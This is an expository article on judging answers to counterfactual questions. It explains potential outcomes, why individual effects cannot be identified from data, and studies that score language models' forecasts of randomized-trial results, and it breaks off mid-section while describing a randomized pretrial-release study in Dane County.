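# Judging answers to counterfactual questions when the counterfactual is never observed

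## Why the true answer to a counterfactual question never appears

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. Suppose a patient with an infection takes a drug and is well within a week. Would the patient have recovered without it? Doctors, courts and economists have long asked such questions, and people now also ask AI systems whether another treatment, policy or line of code would have worked better.

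Answers to counterfactual questions are hard to grade. If a patient took a drug, nobody saw how that week would have gone without it, and no later examination can reveal that. An evaluator (the person, model or procedure that grades an answer) therefore has no answer key, and neither does a developer training a system to answer well. Both must use substitutes for the missing fact, such as the results of randomized trials, simulated worlds, software that can run twice from the same state, or the judgement of trained raters.

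### Potential outcomes

Statisticians use a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended in the 1970s. A patient's potential outcomes are Y(1), the outcome the patient would have with the drug, and Y(0), the outcome the same patient would have without it. Each is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. The individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0), is +1 if the patient recovers only with the drug, −1 if only without it, and 0 if the drug makes no difference. The average treatment effect is the mean of the individual effects over a population.

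Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this obstacle its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. A unit is whatever receives the action, such as a patient, a school or a computer. In one of Holland's examples, a fourth grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one and then takes a test. The school can learn the child's score after only one of the programmes, so it cannot learn the difference between the two scores.

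A randomized trial avoids part of the problem. The table below gives the full truth about four invented patients, two of whom are randomly assigned to receive the drug. The researchers running the trial see only the last two columns.

| Patient | Y(1) | Y(0) | Individual effect | Lot | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +1 | drug | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | drug | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | +1 | no drug | 0 |
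| D | 0 | 1 | −1 | no drug | 1 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.5 | +0.25 | | 1 with the drug, 0.5 without |

The recorded difference is 0.5, twice the true average effect, because the trial has only four patients. But there are six ways to choose two patients out of four, and the six resulting differences average exactly 0.25. In a large trial, chance matters little, so the recorded difference comes close to the true average effect. This works because the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) equals the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0). Each of these means involves only one action, so separate groups of patients can supply them.

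Adding more rows never reveals the individual effect for any row. If the Y(0) values for A, B, C and D were 1, 1, 0 and 0 instead of 0, 1, 0 and 1, the column means would stay the same, but the drug would help only C and harm nobody, instead of helping two patients and harming one. Trials on a million patients like the original four and a million like the altered four would both show 75% recovery with the drug and 50% without. But among patients who took the drug and recovered, two in three would not have recovered without it in the original population, compared with one in three in the altered one. Trial results of this kind therefore leave a range of possible answers, which statisticians describe by its lowest and highest values, or bounds.

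Random assignment also matters. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who prefers one of two treatments for sicker patients. Even if the treatments are equally good, the patients on the preferred one will do worse. This is confounding, a difference between treated and untreated units, other than the treatment, that also affects the outcome. Confounding can be subtle. If wanting a drug is associated with poor health, for example, people who seek it would differ from those who don't even if none of them took it. Random assignment removes confounding on average because it does not depend on the patient's health or wishes.

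### Average over many units, or restore one

Holland divided the ways around the fundamental problem into a statistical solution and a scientific one. The statistical solution, shown in the table, gives up the effect on a single unit and estimates an average over many. Holland acknowledged that if effects vary a lot from unit to unit, the average may be irrelevant to the unit somebody cares about, "no matter how carefully we estimate it". An analyst can apply the average to individuals by assuming that the effect is the same for everyone, and can partly check this by estimating the average in separate subgroups. Different averages refute the assumption, but matching ones only make it plausible, since every subgroup may include both patients who were helped and patients who were harmed.

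The scientific solution estimates the effect on a single unit by assuming that the unit stays the same over time or that another unit is just like it. In the first case, an experimenter assumes that the unit responds the same way whenever the test takes place, and that one exposure doesn't affect the next. The experimenter can then apply one action, measure the result, apply the other action and measure again. This is how people come to believe that a switch turns on the light in a room. Holland points out that this belief takes a lot for granted, since one flick of the switch would show very little if the light had already been going on and off by itself. In the second case, the experimenter assumes that two units are alike, applies a different action to each and takes the difference between the results. Laboratory scientists prepare their specimens carefully to make this assumption believable.

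Neither version suits the patient with the infection. The drug or the passage of a week has changed the patient, and another patient who looks the same may differ in some way that matters. Machines are better candidates, and perhaps the best is a computer program whose operator has saved its complete state. But even then, sameness is an assumption. Holland thinks careful work can persuade a scientist and others that the assumption is right, but can't make them certain.

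### What each kind of question leaves to observe

People ask AI systems at least three kinds of "what if" question, which differ considerably in how much of the answer anyone can ever learn.

Whether a reminder letter would raise attendance at a clinic is an interventional question, meaning one about what happens on average, or in distribution, when somebody imposes an action. Answering it doesn't require knowing both potential outcomes for any one patient. The clinic can send letters to a random half of its patients and estimate the effect by comparing attendance in the two halves. Evaluators can then check an AI system's prediction against that estimate, though both will have some sampling error.

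Advice about one future case is harder to judge. Suppose a system tells a doctor that a particular patient has a 70% chance of recovery with a drug and a 40% chance without it. Once the patient either takes the drug or goes without it, only the forecast for that choice can ever be checked against an outcome. The usual measure for checking it is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 for no recovery), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. If the patient takes the drug, the 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the patient recovers and 0.49 if not.

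Brier (1950) devised the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, aiming to ensure that forecasters gained nothing by stating a probability they did not believe. Brier's original version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern range. Ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, compared with 0.42 for forecasting rain's actual frequency of 30% every time. Calculating these scores requires a record of whether it rained, but there is no record of the outcome for the 40% forecast about the patient without the drug.

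Data from many patients can partly make up for the missing outcomes. If the drug is assigned at random, an evaluator can score the "with" forecasts on patients who took it and the "without" forecasts on patients who did not. But a system could do well on both sets and still be wrong about which patients recovered because of the drug, since no patient appears in both.

When a counterfactual question is about one past case, no later event can answer it. Dawid and Musio illustrate this with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug made by Pfizer, had given them diabetes. One of the cases selected for closer attention was that of Juanita, aged 55. While Juanita is still deciding whether to take the drug, the relevant unknowns are events, namely whether she will develop diabetes if she takes it and whether she will if she does not. Once she has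 taken 80 mg a day for three years and developed diabetes, both facts are known, and the question is whether the drug caused the diabetes. "There is no unknown event about which we require inference," Dawid and Musio write. The court also separated the general question from the individual one. It was willing to consider that the drug could cause diabetes at the 80 mg dose, though not at lower doses, but it held that the women in the selected cases could not establish that it had caused theirs.

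*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) defines a group effect as the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among units that share certain characteristics, and an individual effect as the same average conditioned also on the outcome that actually occurred. Once we learn that Juanita developed diabetes, the question concerns an individual effect instead of a group effect. A trial is then insufficient to answer it, because we have to use her outcome under one action to judge what her outcome would have been under the other.

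A question about a past case may also fail to pick out a single alternative. If we ask whether Juanita developed diabetes because she took 80 mg for three years, we could be comparing that with taking nothing, taking 40 mg, or stopping after two years. Dawid and Musio also describe suits in which American states sought the extra health costs that arose because tobacco companies had kept quiet about the dangers of smoking. If the companies had spoken up, more people would have quit and lived longer, and the health services might have spent more on them. The claim apparently makes sense only if we imagine people who live exactly as long as they did, but in better health. Dawid and Musio consider the choice of what to hold fixed a matter of imagination rather than science. An evaluator who has not decided what to hold fixed cannot fault an AI system for its choice.

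### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Training on what actually happened cannot be enough to answer counterfactual questions, however much data there is. *Counterfactual World Models* (Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku, 2026) gives a short proof of this for world models, which are AI systems that predict what will happen next after a given action.

Suppose the outcome is a health score between 0 and 1, and each patient has a hidden feature U, distributed uniformly over that range. In the "matching" model, Y(0) = U and Y(1) = U, so the drug changes nobody's score. In the "mirrored" model, Y(0) = U and Y(1) = 1 − U, so patients who would score low without the drug score high with it, and vice versa.

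In a trial, untreated patients' scores are spread uniformly from 0 to 1 under both models, because Y(0) = U in each. Treated patients' scores are also uniform under both, because 1 − U is uniform whenever U is. The average effect is zero in both models. As long as each patient contributes one outcome under one action, the records from the two models follow the same distribution, however many patients the trial has.

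An untreated patient who scored 0.9 would have scored 0.9 with the drug under the matching model, but 0.1 under the mirrored model. In general, for a patient with Y(0) = y, the two answers are y and 1 − y.

Let Z be the estimate that some method produces for this patient. The method has the same evidence to work with in both models, so Z has the same distribution in both. Its mean squared error is the mean of (Z − y)² in the matching model and the mean of (Z − (1 − y))² in the mirrored one. Add the two, halve the sum, and the result is

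mean of (Z − ½)² + (y − ½)².

The larger of two errors is at least as big as their average, and the first term cannot be negative, so the method must have an error of at least (y − ½)² in at least one of the two models. Always answering ½ gives exactly that error in both, so this is the lowest error any method can guarantee. It is 0.16 for the patient who scored 0.9 and 1/12, or about 0.083, averaged over all patients. It is largest for patients with scores near 0 or 1, where it approaches 1/4.

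The figure of 1/12 is also the variance of a uniform variable, which is the error of somebody who guesses the mean without looking at the patient. In the worst case, then, the patient's actual outcome does not help predict the other one. Somebody who knew which model was true would make no error.

Statisticians call a quantity identified when the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) requires the quantity to be computable from the data in the same way in every model of a given class. A quantity is therefore not identified if two models in the class agree on the data but give it different values. The matching and mirrored models give different values for the individual effect, so it is not identified here, although the average effect is.

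Balestriero and colleagues prove a general version of this example for predictors that turn random noise into outcomes. Relabeling the noise separately for each action can change the answers to counterfactual questions while leaving every observable distribution unchanged. This is possible with any continuous source of noise. A predictor can therefore get the distribution of outcomes for each action exactly right and still be wrong about what would have happened in a given case.

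An assumption about how outcomes arise could break the tie. The most common way to state one is with a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable is produced from its causes and from unobserved background factors. The matching and mirrored models are both of this type, with U as the background factor. Choosing one set of equations over the other determines the answer, and the data provide no basis for that choice. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) states that any statement about how the background factors under one intervention relate to those under another is in principle untestable.

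Researchers have long disagreed about how much this should worry anyone. Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, objected that researchers can neither observe counterfactual outcomes nor check the assumptions they make about them, even though their conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that statistics had seen "many well-meaning crusades against threats from metaphysics". By 2021 Dawid, writing with Musio, held that counterfactuals are unnecessary for working out the effects of an action but needed for deciding what caused an outcome in an individual case. That seems right, and it means that anyone evaluating answers to questions like Juanita's has to make some assumptions.

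Some assumptions are better supported than others, and Balestriero and colleagues take theirs from physics. When an action and a hidden disturbance push on an object as separate forces, their effects nearly add up over a short time. One can therefore estimate the counterfactual outcome by adding the forecast for the alternative action to the observed outcome and subtracting the forecast for the action taken. Suppose a boat is forecast to end up 10 metres east, but a hidden current carries it to 13. If the forecast for another heading is 6 metres, the counterfactual estimate is 13 + 6 − 10, or 9 metres. On four simulated systems, predictions accounted for 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes without this rule and 86–96% with it. The researchers could compute those percentages only because a simulator can rerun the same moment with the same disturbance and a different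 action.

The same rule does badly in the mirrored model. The forecast is ½ under both actions, so the rule returns the patient's actual score, y, when the truth is 1 − y. Its mean squared error is 1/3, four times that of always answering ½. Ordinary data can sometimes reveal the risk of this kind of failure. If outcomes are more spread out under one action than under the other, the disturbance cannot be adding the same amount to both. But equal spreads don't rule the failure out, since the spreads in the mirrored model are equal.

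## Scoring language models' forecasts of randomized trials

The matching and mirrored models imply different answers about individual patients but the same average effect, which a randomized trial can estimate. Evaluators can therefore check a language model's answers to interventional questions against trial results. They give the language model a description of a trial whose results it cannot have seen, ask how large the effect will be, and compare its answer with the published estimate.

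Suppose researchers plan to send reminders to a random half of 2,000 job seekers and record who attends an interview. Before starting, they file a pre-registration, a public, dated description of the trial. A model reads it and forecasts that the reminders will raise attendance by 3 percentage points. The published estimate is 5 points, so the forecast is off by 2. To combine this error with errors in forecasts of wages or test scores, evaluators divide it by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much the outcome varies from person to person. If half of the job seekers attend, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so the error is 0.04 standard deviations.

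An evaluator can ask a model for the effect directly, as in this example, or have the model play the participants. In the simulation that *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes, the evaluator instructs the model to adopt a person's characteristics, presents the material for one arm of the trial (treatment or control), and records the response. The forecast is the difference between the two arms' average responses after many runs. The evaluator could also put the same simulated person through both arms, which no real participant can do, but this would only produce two predictions instead of one, with no extra fact to check them against.

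### Right order, wrong size

In a 2026 *Nature* study, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to forecast the results of 70 survey experiments. The experiments measured 469 effects on 119,330 people in nationally representative American samples. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as members of such samples would, then subtracted one arm's simulated answers from another's to forecast each effect. The forecasts correlated strongly with the actual effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. The correlation stayed high for experiments whose results were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier working paper from the same project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects, where 1 would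 mean that forecasts and results lie on a rising straight line.

The *Nature* study also covered 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many interventions at once. Correlations were lower there, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found similar correlations for GPT-4 (0.89) and 119 human experts (0.87) on a single large experiment about emotions and gender. The older GPT-3.5 had a correlation of only 0.07.

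But Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4's estimates in the *Nature* study were about twice as large as the real effects. A correlation cannot reveal this. Suppose four messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a model forecasts double each time. The correlation between its forecasts and the real effects would still be 1.

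| Message | True effect | Forecast | Error of the forecast | Error of always forecasting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The correlation between the forecasts and the true effects is exactly 1, but their mean squared error is 7.5, the same as if every forecast had been zero. Forecasting 2.5 points for all four messages would reduce the error to 1.25, even though it would give no indication of which message works best.

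Whether this matters depends on what the forecast is for. A campaign that has already decided to send one of the four messages only needs to know the order of their effects. The size of the effect matters to a campaign deciding whether a message is worth its cost, and to researchers planning a trial. The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so researchers who plan for an effect twice the true one will recruit about a quarter of the people they need.

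If forecasts were reliably twice as large as the true effects, researchers could halve them, but they would first have to learn that factor from trials with known results. Real answers from the experiment itself also help, though researchers have to run part of the experiment to get them. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), the typical error in the effects on individuals fell from 0.224 for the raw model to 0.112 after calibration with 25% human labels.

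A test can also leave out effect size. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) drew 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. They removed the numbers, so that "Job training increases income by 30%" became "Job training increases income", and had a GPT model choose between the true conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. The model chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Over repeated attempts, it was nearly always right on 71% of the conclusions and nearly always wrong on 18%, so asking again would not expose those consistent errors. It had more trouble with topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

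### Keeping the results out of the model

The papers in that test were published between 2000 and 2024, so the GPT model's training data may have included some of the results. This problem, called leakage, can make a model seem to forecast results it has only memorized. Chen and colleagues checked experiments from 2024 separately because the training data were less likely to include them. A stricter test would use only results that came out after the training data ended.

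Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, scored language models' forecasts of pre-registered studies whose results first appeared in 2026. GPT-5.5, whose knowledge ended in December 2025, could be tested on results from January onwards, and GPT-6 Astra, whose knowledge ended on 30 April 2026, only on those from May onwards. The models had no web access or other tools while forecasting.

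A publication date is not enough, however, because results often circulate before the paper does. Vivalt searched for early results and found some in seminar abstracts, presentation slides and an earlier programme report. Vivalt dropped the whole paper if any of its results had come out early. The models also had to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the remaining papers but flagged some in papers Vivalt had already excluded, which suggests that the check can work.

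Leakage would probably make errors suspiciously small on a few papers, so Vivalt removed the most accurately forecast papers one at a time, up to about half of the sample. On the remaining papers, each model still did better than always predicting the mean effect from the other papers.

The plans can also contain clues to the results. Five included findings from pilot studies, and one, for a trial on racial discrimination in nursing-home admissions, listed differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points. Excluding the studies with pilot findings removed only 3 of the 21 papers but cut the sample for GPT-6 Astra from 862 questions to 251. Astra's mean squared error rose only from 0.021 to 0.023, while the error from using the other papers' mean as the forecast rose from 0.035 to 0.038. None of this rules out leakage, but a model would have to have seen many hidden results to produce Vivalt's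 findings from memory alone.

### Forecasting economics trials from 2026

Vivalt started with 100 candidate records and kept 39 papers, on subjects such as job search, AI tutoring and property tax appeals. All but two used randomization. The exceptions, on school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, compared changes over time between groups. Such estimates need to be checked before forecasts can be scored against them.

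Claude Opus 5 drafted forecasting questions from the plans alone, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. A typical question was by how many percentage points several pooled treatments would change the chance that a shop visitor buys something. The plans yielded 14,103 questions, but the papers often did not report a matching number, or reported it in a form that Vivalt could not standardize. After further checks that each question and its result concerned the same thing, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

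On the 862 questions from May onwards, Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for the mean of the other papers. Its average error was 0.098, against 0.122. The average is much higher than the median because a few papers produced large errors. Squared errors weight such misses heavily. Vivalt averaged the squared errors within each paper before averaging across papers, so that a paper with hundreds of questions would not dominate.

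| Forecaster, results from May 2026 onwards | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.040 |
| Mean effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's figure is 39% below that of forecasting the other papers' mean and 47% below that of always forecasting zero. These are real gains over crude baselines. In a more demanding comparison, Vivalt used older trials of development programmes to predict further trials of the same programme and outcome, with a median error of 0.093. But the older effects were larger, and once Vivalt rescaled them to a similar size, their mean squared error was no longer significantly different from Astra's (0.035 against Astra's 0.021, p = 0.12). The test included no human forecasters.

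Astra's forecasts did not show the doubling that appeared in GPT-4's simulations. The line of best fit between Astra's forecasts and the reported effects had a slope of 0.86. Forecasts that did not systematically exaggerate or understate the effects would give a slope of 1.

The models also gave a range for each effect, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If a model's ranges are well calibrated, 80% of the published estimates should fall inside them. The share was between 74.7% and 82.9% for five models, but only 65.3% for GPT-5.1. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so readers can use the width to tell, to some extent, which forecasts to distrust. Vivalt suggests that researchers might concentrate their trials on questions where the ranges are wide and the answer could change a policy.

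### Noise in the published estimate

Like the result of the four-patient trial, any published effect contains some chance error, so even a perfect forecast would miss it.

Let *f* be the forecast, *t* the true average effect and *t* + *e* the published estimate, where *e* is the trial's chance error. The squared error is

(*f* − *t* − *e*)² = (*f* − *t*)² − 2(*f* − *t*)*e* + *e*².

If the forecast has nothing to do with the chance error, the middle term averages out to zero over many trials. The average of *e*² is the square of the standard error, which researchers normally report with their estimate. So, on average,

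squared error against the published estimate = squared error against the truth + (standard error)².

If the trials' standard error is 0.1, a forecaster who always stated the true effect would still have a mean squared error of 0.01. Vivalt therefore subtracted the squared standard error from each squared error before averaging. On the 538 questions that allowed this, Astra's mean squared error fell from 0.0236 to 0.0145, so almost two-fifths of its apparent error came from noise in the trials' estimates. The error from using the other papers' mean as the forecast fell by the same amount, from 0.0414 to 0.0323. The subtraction never changes which forecaster has the lower error on a set of questions, but it shows how much room for improvement remains.

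The correction depends on the forecast being unrelated to the chance error, and leakage breaks that condition. A model that has memorized the published estimate reproduces its chance error too, so its raw error would be zero and its corrected error negative. A negative value on a single question is weak evidence of a problem, because *e* may happen to be small. A clearly negative average over many questions would be a reason to suspect leakage or overstated standard errors.

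### Realistic answers do not guarantee accurate effects

When no trial results exist, developers often judge simulated participants by how closely their answers resemble those of real people. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether this resemblance predicts accurate estimates of treatment effects. It used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated each participant from a profile that included age, education and political views.

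On a scale of 0 to 100, the models' answers differed from the real participants' by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average. Two simple regressions fitted to human data were only slightly more accurate, with average errors of 23.0 and 23.7 points. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' errors of 4.3 to 4.4.

A simulation can come close to the average in each arm of a trial and still get the effect wrong, because an effect is usually a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose average support for a policy is 60 without a message and 62 with it. A simulation that gives 58 and 64 is off by 2 points in each arm, but it predicts an effect of 6 points instead of 2. A simulation that gives 50 and 52 is off by 10 points in each arm but gets the effect right.

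Across countries, realism and accuracy had a correlation of just 0.10. The correlation may be weak partly because the benchmark is noisy. With 12 arms in each of 62 countries, the average arm in a country had about 80 people. If their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, chance would typically move the difference between two such arms by about 4 points. This noise could account for much of the regressions' error, but not for the models doing twice as badly, since both were scored against the same benchmark.

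Choosing a prompt by how realistic its answers were usually made the estimated effects less accurate. For people who had received no message, the most realistic answers came from a prompt that included examples of how similar people had responded. When Li and Ji applied this prompt to the whole experiment, errors in the effects rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The largest increase, from 8.4 to 44.2 points, was for Claude 3 Haiku on an outcome that measured action. A different prompt, which had the model reason from a person's values to their behaviour, lowered the error in eight of the nine combinations, but developers who looked only at realism would have had no consistent reason to choose it.

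The largest errors throughout were on the action outcome, a task in which participants worked to have trees planted. Among real people, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with doing this work. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and higher with the other two. Li and Ji also rewrote some of the messages to argue the opposite. The model's predicted effects on attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but its predicted effects on action followed no consistent pattern. The models' predictions of people's actions seem to have been based partly on the attitudes those people would express.

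### Training on past experiments

Further training on real experiments might help a general-purpose model that exaggerates effects or confuses attitudes with actions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, built a dataset for this purpose called SocSci210, with 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 American experiments. They trained models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

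The measure was the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the simulated answers would have to move, on average, along a 0-to-1 scale to match the distribution of real ones. Training reduced this distance by 26% for one model, Qwen2.5-14B, from 0.205 to 0.151. For comparison, spreading answers evenly over the scale gave 0.203, and resampling the real answers gave 0.125. Accuracy on individual answers fell from 72.9% to 69.5%, partly because a model can score well on individuals by always answering near the middle.

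Gains were larger when a model had already trained on other arms of the same experiment. Reasoning traces, which are short written explanations of why a person might answer as they did, helped in this setting. Training another model, LLaMA3-8B, with these traces cut the distance on new arms by 71%.

Kolluri and colleagues did not report errors in the predicted effects, so their results don't show whether training on past experiments improves forecasts of effects in new ones. They argue that the distribution in each arm is what matters, because researchers calculate effects from it. This is correct if the predicted distributions match perfectly, but a distance of 0.151 allows the average answer in an arm to be wrong by up to 15 points on a 100-point scale. The effect would be off by 30 points if one arm were too high by that much and the other too low, though it would be exactly right if both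 were too high by the same amount.

### Four forecasts of one payment

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) measured those errors on two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. Administrative records confirmed who got vaccinated. One arm of the Swedish trial offered people 200 kronor for a first dose. The researchers kept 60% of the participants as a benchmark, and in that group the payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points.

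The researchers trained four freely downloadable language models on 87,680 records from eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys, then used each model to predict whether each participant would get vaccinated. The four models' estimates of the payment's effect were 45, 20, 8 and −5 percentage points.

The training data gave the models little chance to learn the payment's effect. Only two of the cash incentives in it came with observed vaccinations. One had raised uptake by 1 point, and the other appeared to have lowered it by 14, but only because of a labelling error. For three of the models, the wording of the treatment accounted for 61–72% of the variation in predictions, although treatment explained just 0.2% of the variation in what people did. Even before this training, when the same models had put the payment's effect between 0.2 and 8.4 points, one of them had predicted an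 effect of 43 points for another Swedish arm, which asked people to think of arguments for vaccination, when the benchmark showed 0.5.

GPT-4o, which received no extra training, predicted an effect of 4.2 points from the payment, the same as the trial's published estimate. OpenAI trained the model after publication, so the answer may have been in its training data. But a model cannot always reproduce the results of a trial in its training data. OLMo 2, one of the downloadable models, did not reproduce the Swedish trial's results, even though the trial is in its public training data.

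Batistoni and colleagues also trained the models on a pilot, a random fifth of the trial. The predicted vaccination rates came close to the real ones, but the predicted effects followed the pilot's chance errors. In the pilot, the payment appeared to raise vaccination by 1.6 points, and the models trained only on the pilot predicted increases of 1.6 to 2.8 points. These Swedish models were also fairly good at identifying who would get vaccinated, with Brier scores 15–17% better than those from forecasting each arm's overall rate. But the Brier score is a poor measure of how well they predicted the payment's effect, because a 5-point change in vaccination alters it by only about 0.002.

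Noise limits what an evaluator can conclude from the less extreme forecasts. In resampling, chance alone produced a typical error of up to 3.5 points across the Swedish arms and 14.3 across the Ghanaian ones, where the researchers had randomized whole villages. Forecasting no effect for every arm gave errors of 2.3 and 10.2 points, both within those limits. With trials of this size, an evaluator can reject a forecast of 45 points but cannot tell a good forecast from a forecast of no effect.

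Poor forecasts may still be useful inside a trial, because even biased predictions can make its estimate more precise if the trial's own data are used to correct them. In *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025) proved this for one such method. In Sweden, a related correction improved precision by at most as much as adding 15% more participants would have, and a simple regression on four questions about vaccine attitudes did nearly as well.

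### Why the findings differ

The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 50 percentage points, so Astra's median error in the economics trials corresponds to at most 2.7 points. The four models trained on other vaccination studies misestimated the effect of the Swedish payment by 3 to 40 points. These errors differ partly because the first is a median over hundreds of questions, while the others come from one arm of one trial. Vivalt also found large errors, with a mean squared error above 0.10 for 16 combinations of paper and model. That means a typical error of more than 0.3 standard deviations, or at least about 16 points on an evenly split yes-or-no outcome.

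The two studies also scored forecasts differently. Ashokkumar and colleagues' main result is a correlation, which is unaffected when every predicted effect is twice as large as it should be. Li and Ji measured the size of the error, which such overestimates increase. GPT-4's success in one study and the smaller models' failure in the other may therefore be less contradictory than they look.

The researchers also obtained the forecasts in different ways. Vivalt asked for the effect itself, while Li and Ji simulated people one at a time and subtracted one arm's average from the other's, as did Batistoni and colleagues. Asking directly probably helps, because a model can then use the fact that most interventions have small effects. When it simulates one participant, the task doesn't prompt it to consider how much the two arms usually differ, and small shifts in each arm's average can be larger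 than the effect.

Vivalt's models were also much newer and larger. Newer models did somewhat better on the same questions, but even GPT-5.1 beat the mean of the other papers, so the latest advances in capability cannot be the whole explanation. Li and Ji leave open whether their result would hold for larger or newer models. The outcomes also differed. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 forecast survey answers to short texts. Such answers are closer to a language model's training text than the decision to get vaccinated in a Ghanaian village is.

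These differences occurred together, so nobody can yet say how much each contributed. A useful next test would run the same new model on the same unseen trials twice, once asking it for the effect directly and once having it simulate the participants. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) observe in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers still have little guidance on when simulations support valid conclusions about people.

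### What a good score licenses

If a system scores well on many unseen trials, its developer can reasonably claim that it forecasts the average effects of actions similar to those researchers test in trials. But good scores on trials of tutoring, job-search help and information campaigns are weak evidence that it can forecast the effects of a new currency or a war, which nobody tests in randomized trials. Even among trials, Vivalt could score only about a tenth of the questions that the plans suggested, and only for studies with detailed public descriptions. Forecasts tended to be better when the descriptions were longer.

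The score provides no evidence about individuals, because a trial's averages fit both the matching and the mirrored model. Reproducing a known person's opinions is a simpler task, but Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports that "digital twins", simulations of particular people, do not yet replicate those people's views.

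## Randomizing decisions that an algorithm advises on: pretrial release in Dane County

Courts, hospitals and banks make far more decisions than researchers run trials, so their records offer many cases for checking an algorithm's forecasts. But the records have gaps, because each decision prevents some outcomes from being observed. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home to await trial. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime at home.

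Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions select which cases have a recorded outcome, or "label". It also arises in medicine. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have a recorded outcome, and it relies on experts' guesses for the rest.

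### Why released defendants are a misleading test

A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to commit a crime or miss a court date if released. Suppose a court gives 200 defendants a high score and 200 a low one. The judge also reads the police reports, which don't affect the score, and jails the 100 high-scoring defendants whose reports mention threats.

| Group | Defendants | Would reoffend if released | Judge's decision | Reoffences on record |
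|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, threats | 100 | 80 | jail | none |
| High score, no threats | 100 | 20 | release | 20 |
| Low score | 200 | 40 | release | 40 |

If the judge released everyone, 50% of the high-scoring defendants would reoffend, compared with 20% of the others, so the score is informative. But among the defendants the judge actually released, 20% of each group reoffend, so the score looks uninformative.

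The opposite mistake would be more dangerous. An algorithm trained on these records would estimate that only 20% of high-scoring defendants reoffend, and it might recommend releasing them all. Of the 100 extra people released, 80 would reoffend.

The records are misleading here because the judge acted on information they leave out. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) argues that real judges probably do the same. If the records held everything the judge considered, an analyst could estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released by comparing them with similar defendants who were.

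Another approach uses differences between judges. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, a lenient judge's records include outcomes for the kind of defendant a strict judge would have jailed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work that used these differences to show that algorithms could outperform some judges in reducing reoffending. But the records still lack outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

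### Randomizing the advice

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomized whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation, but the judge always made the decision. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score a defendant's risk of missing court, of new criminal activity and of new violent criminal activity. A formula turned these scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court that requires no payment.

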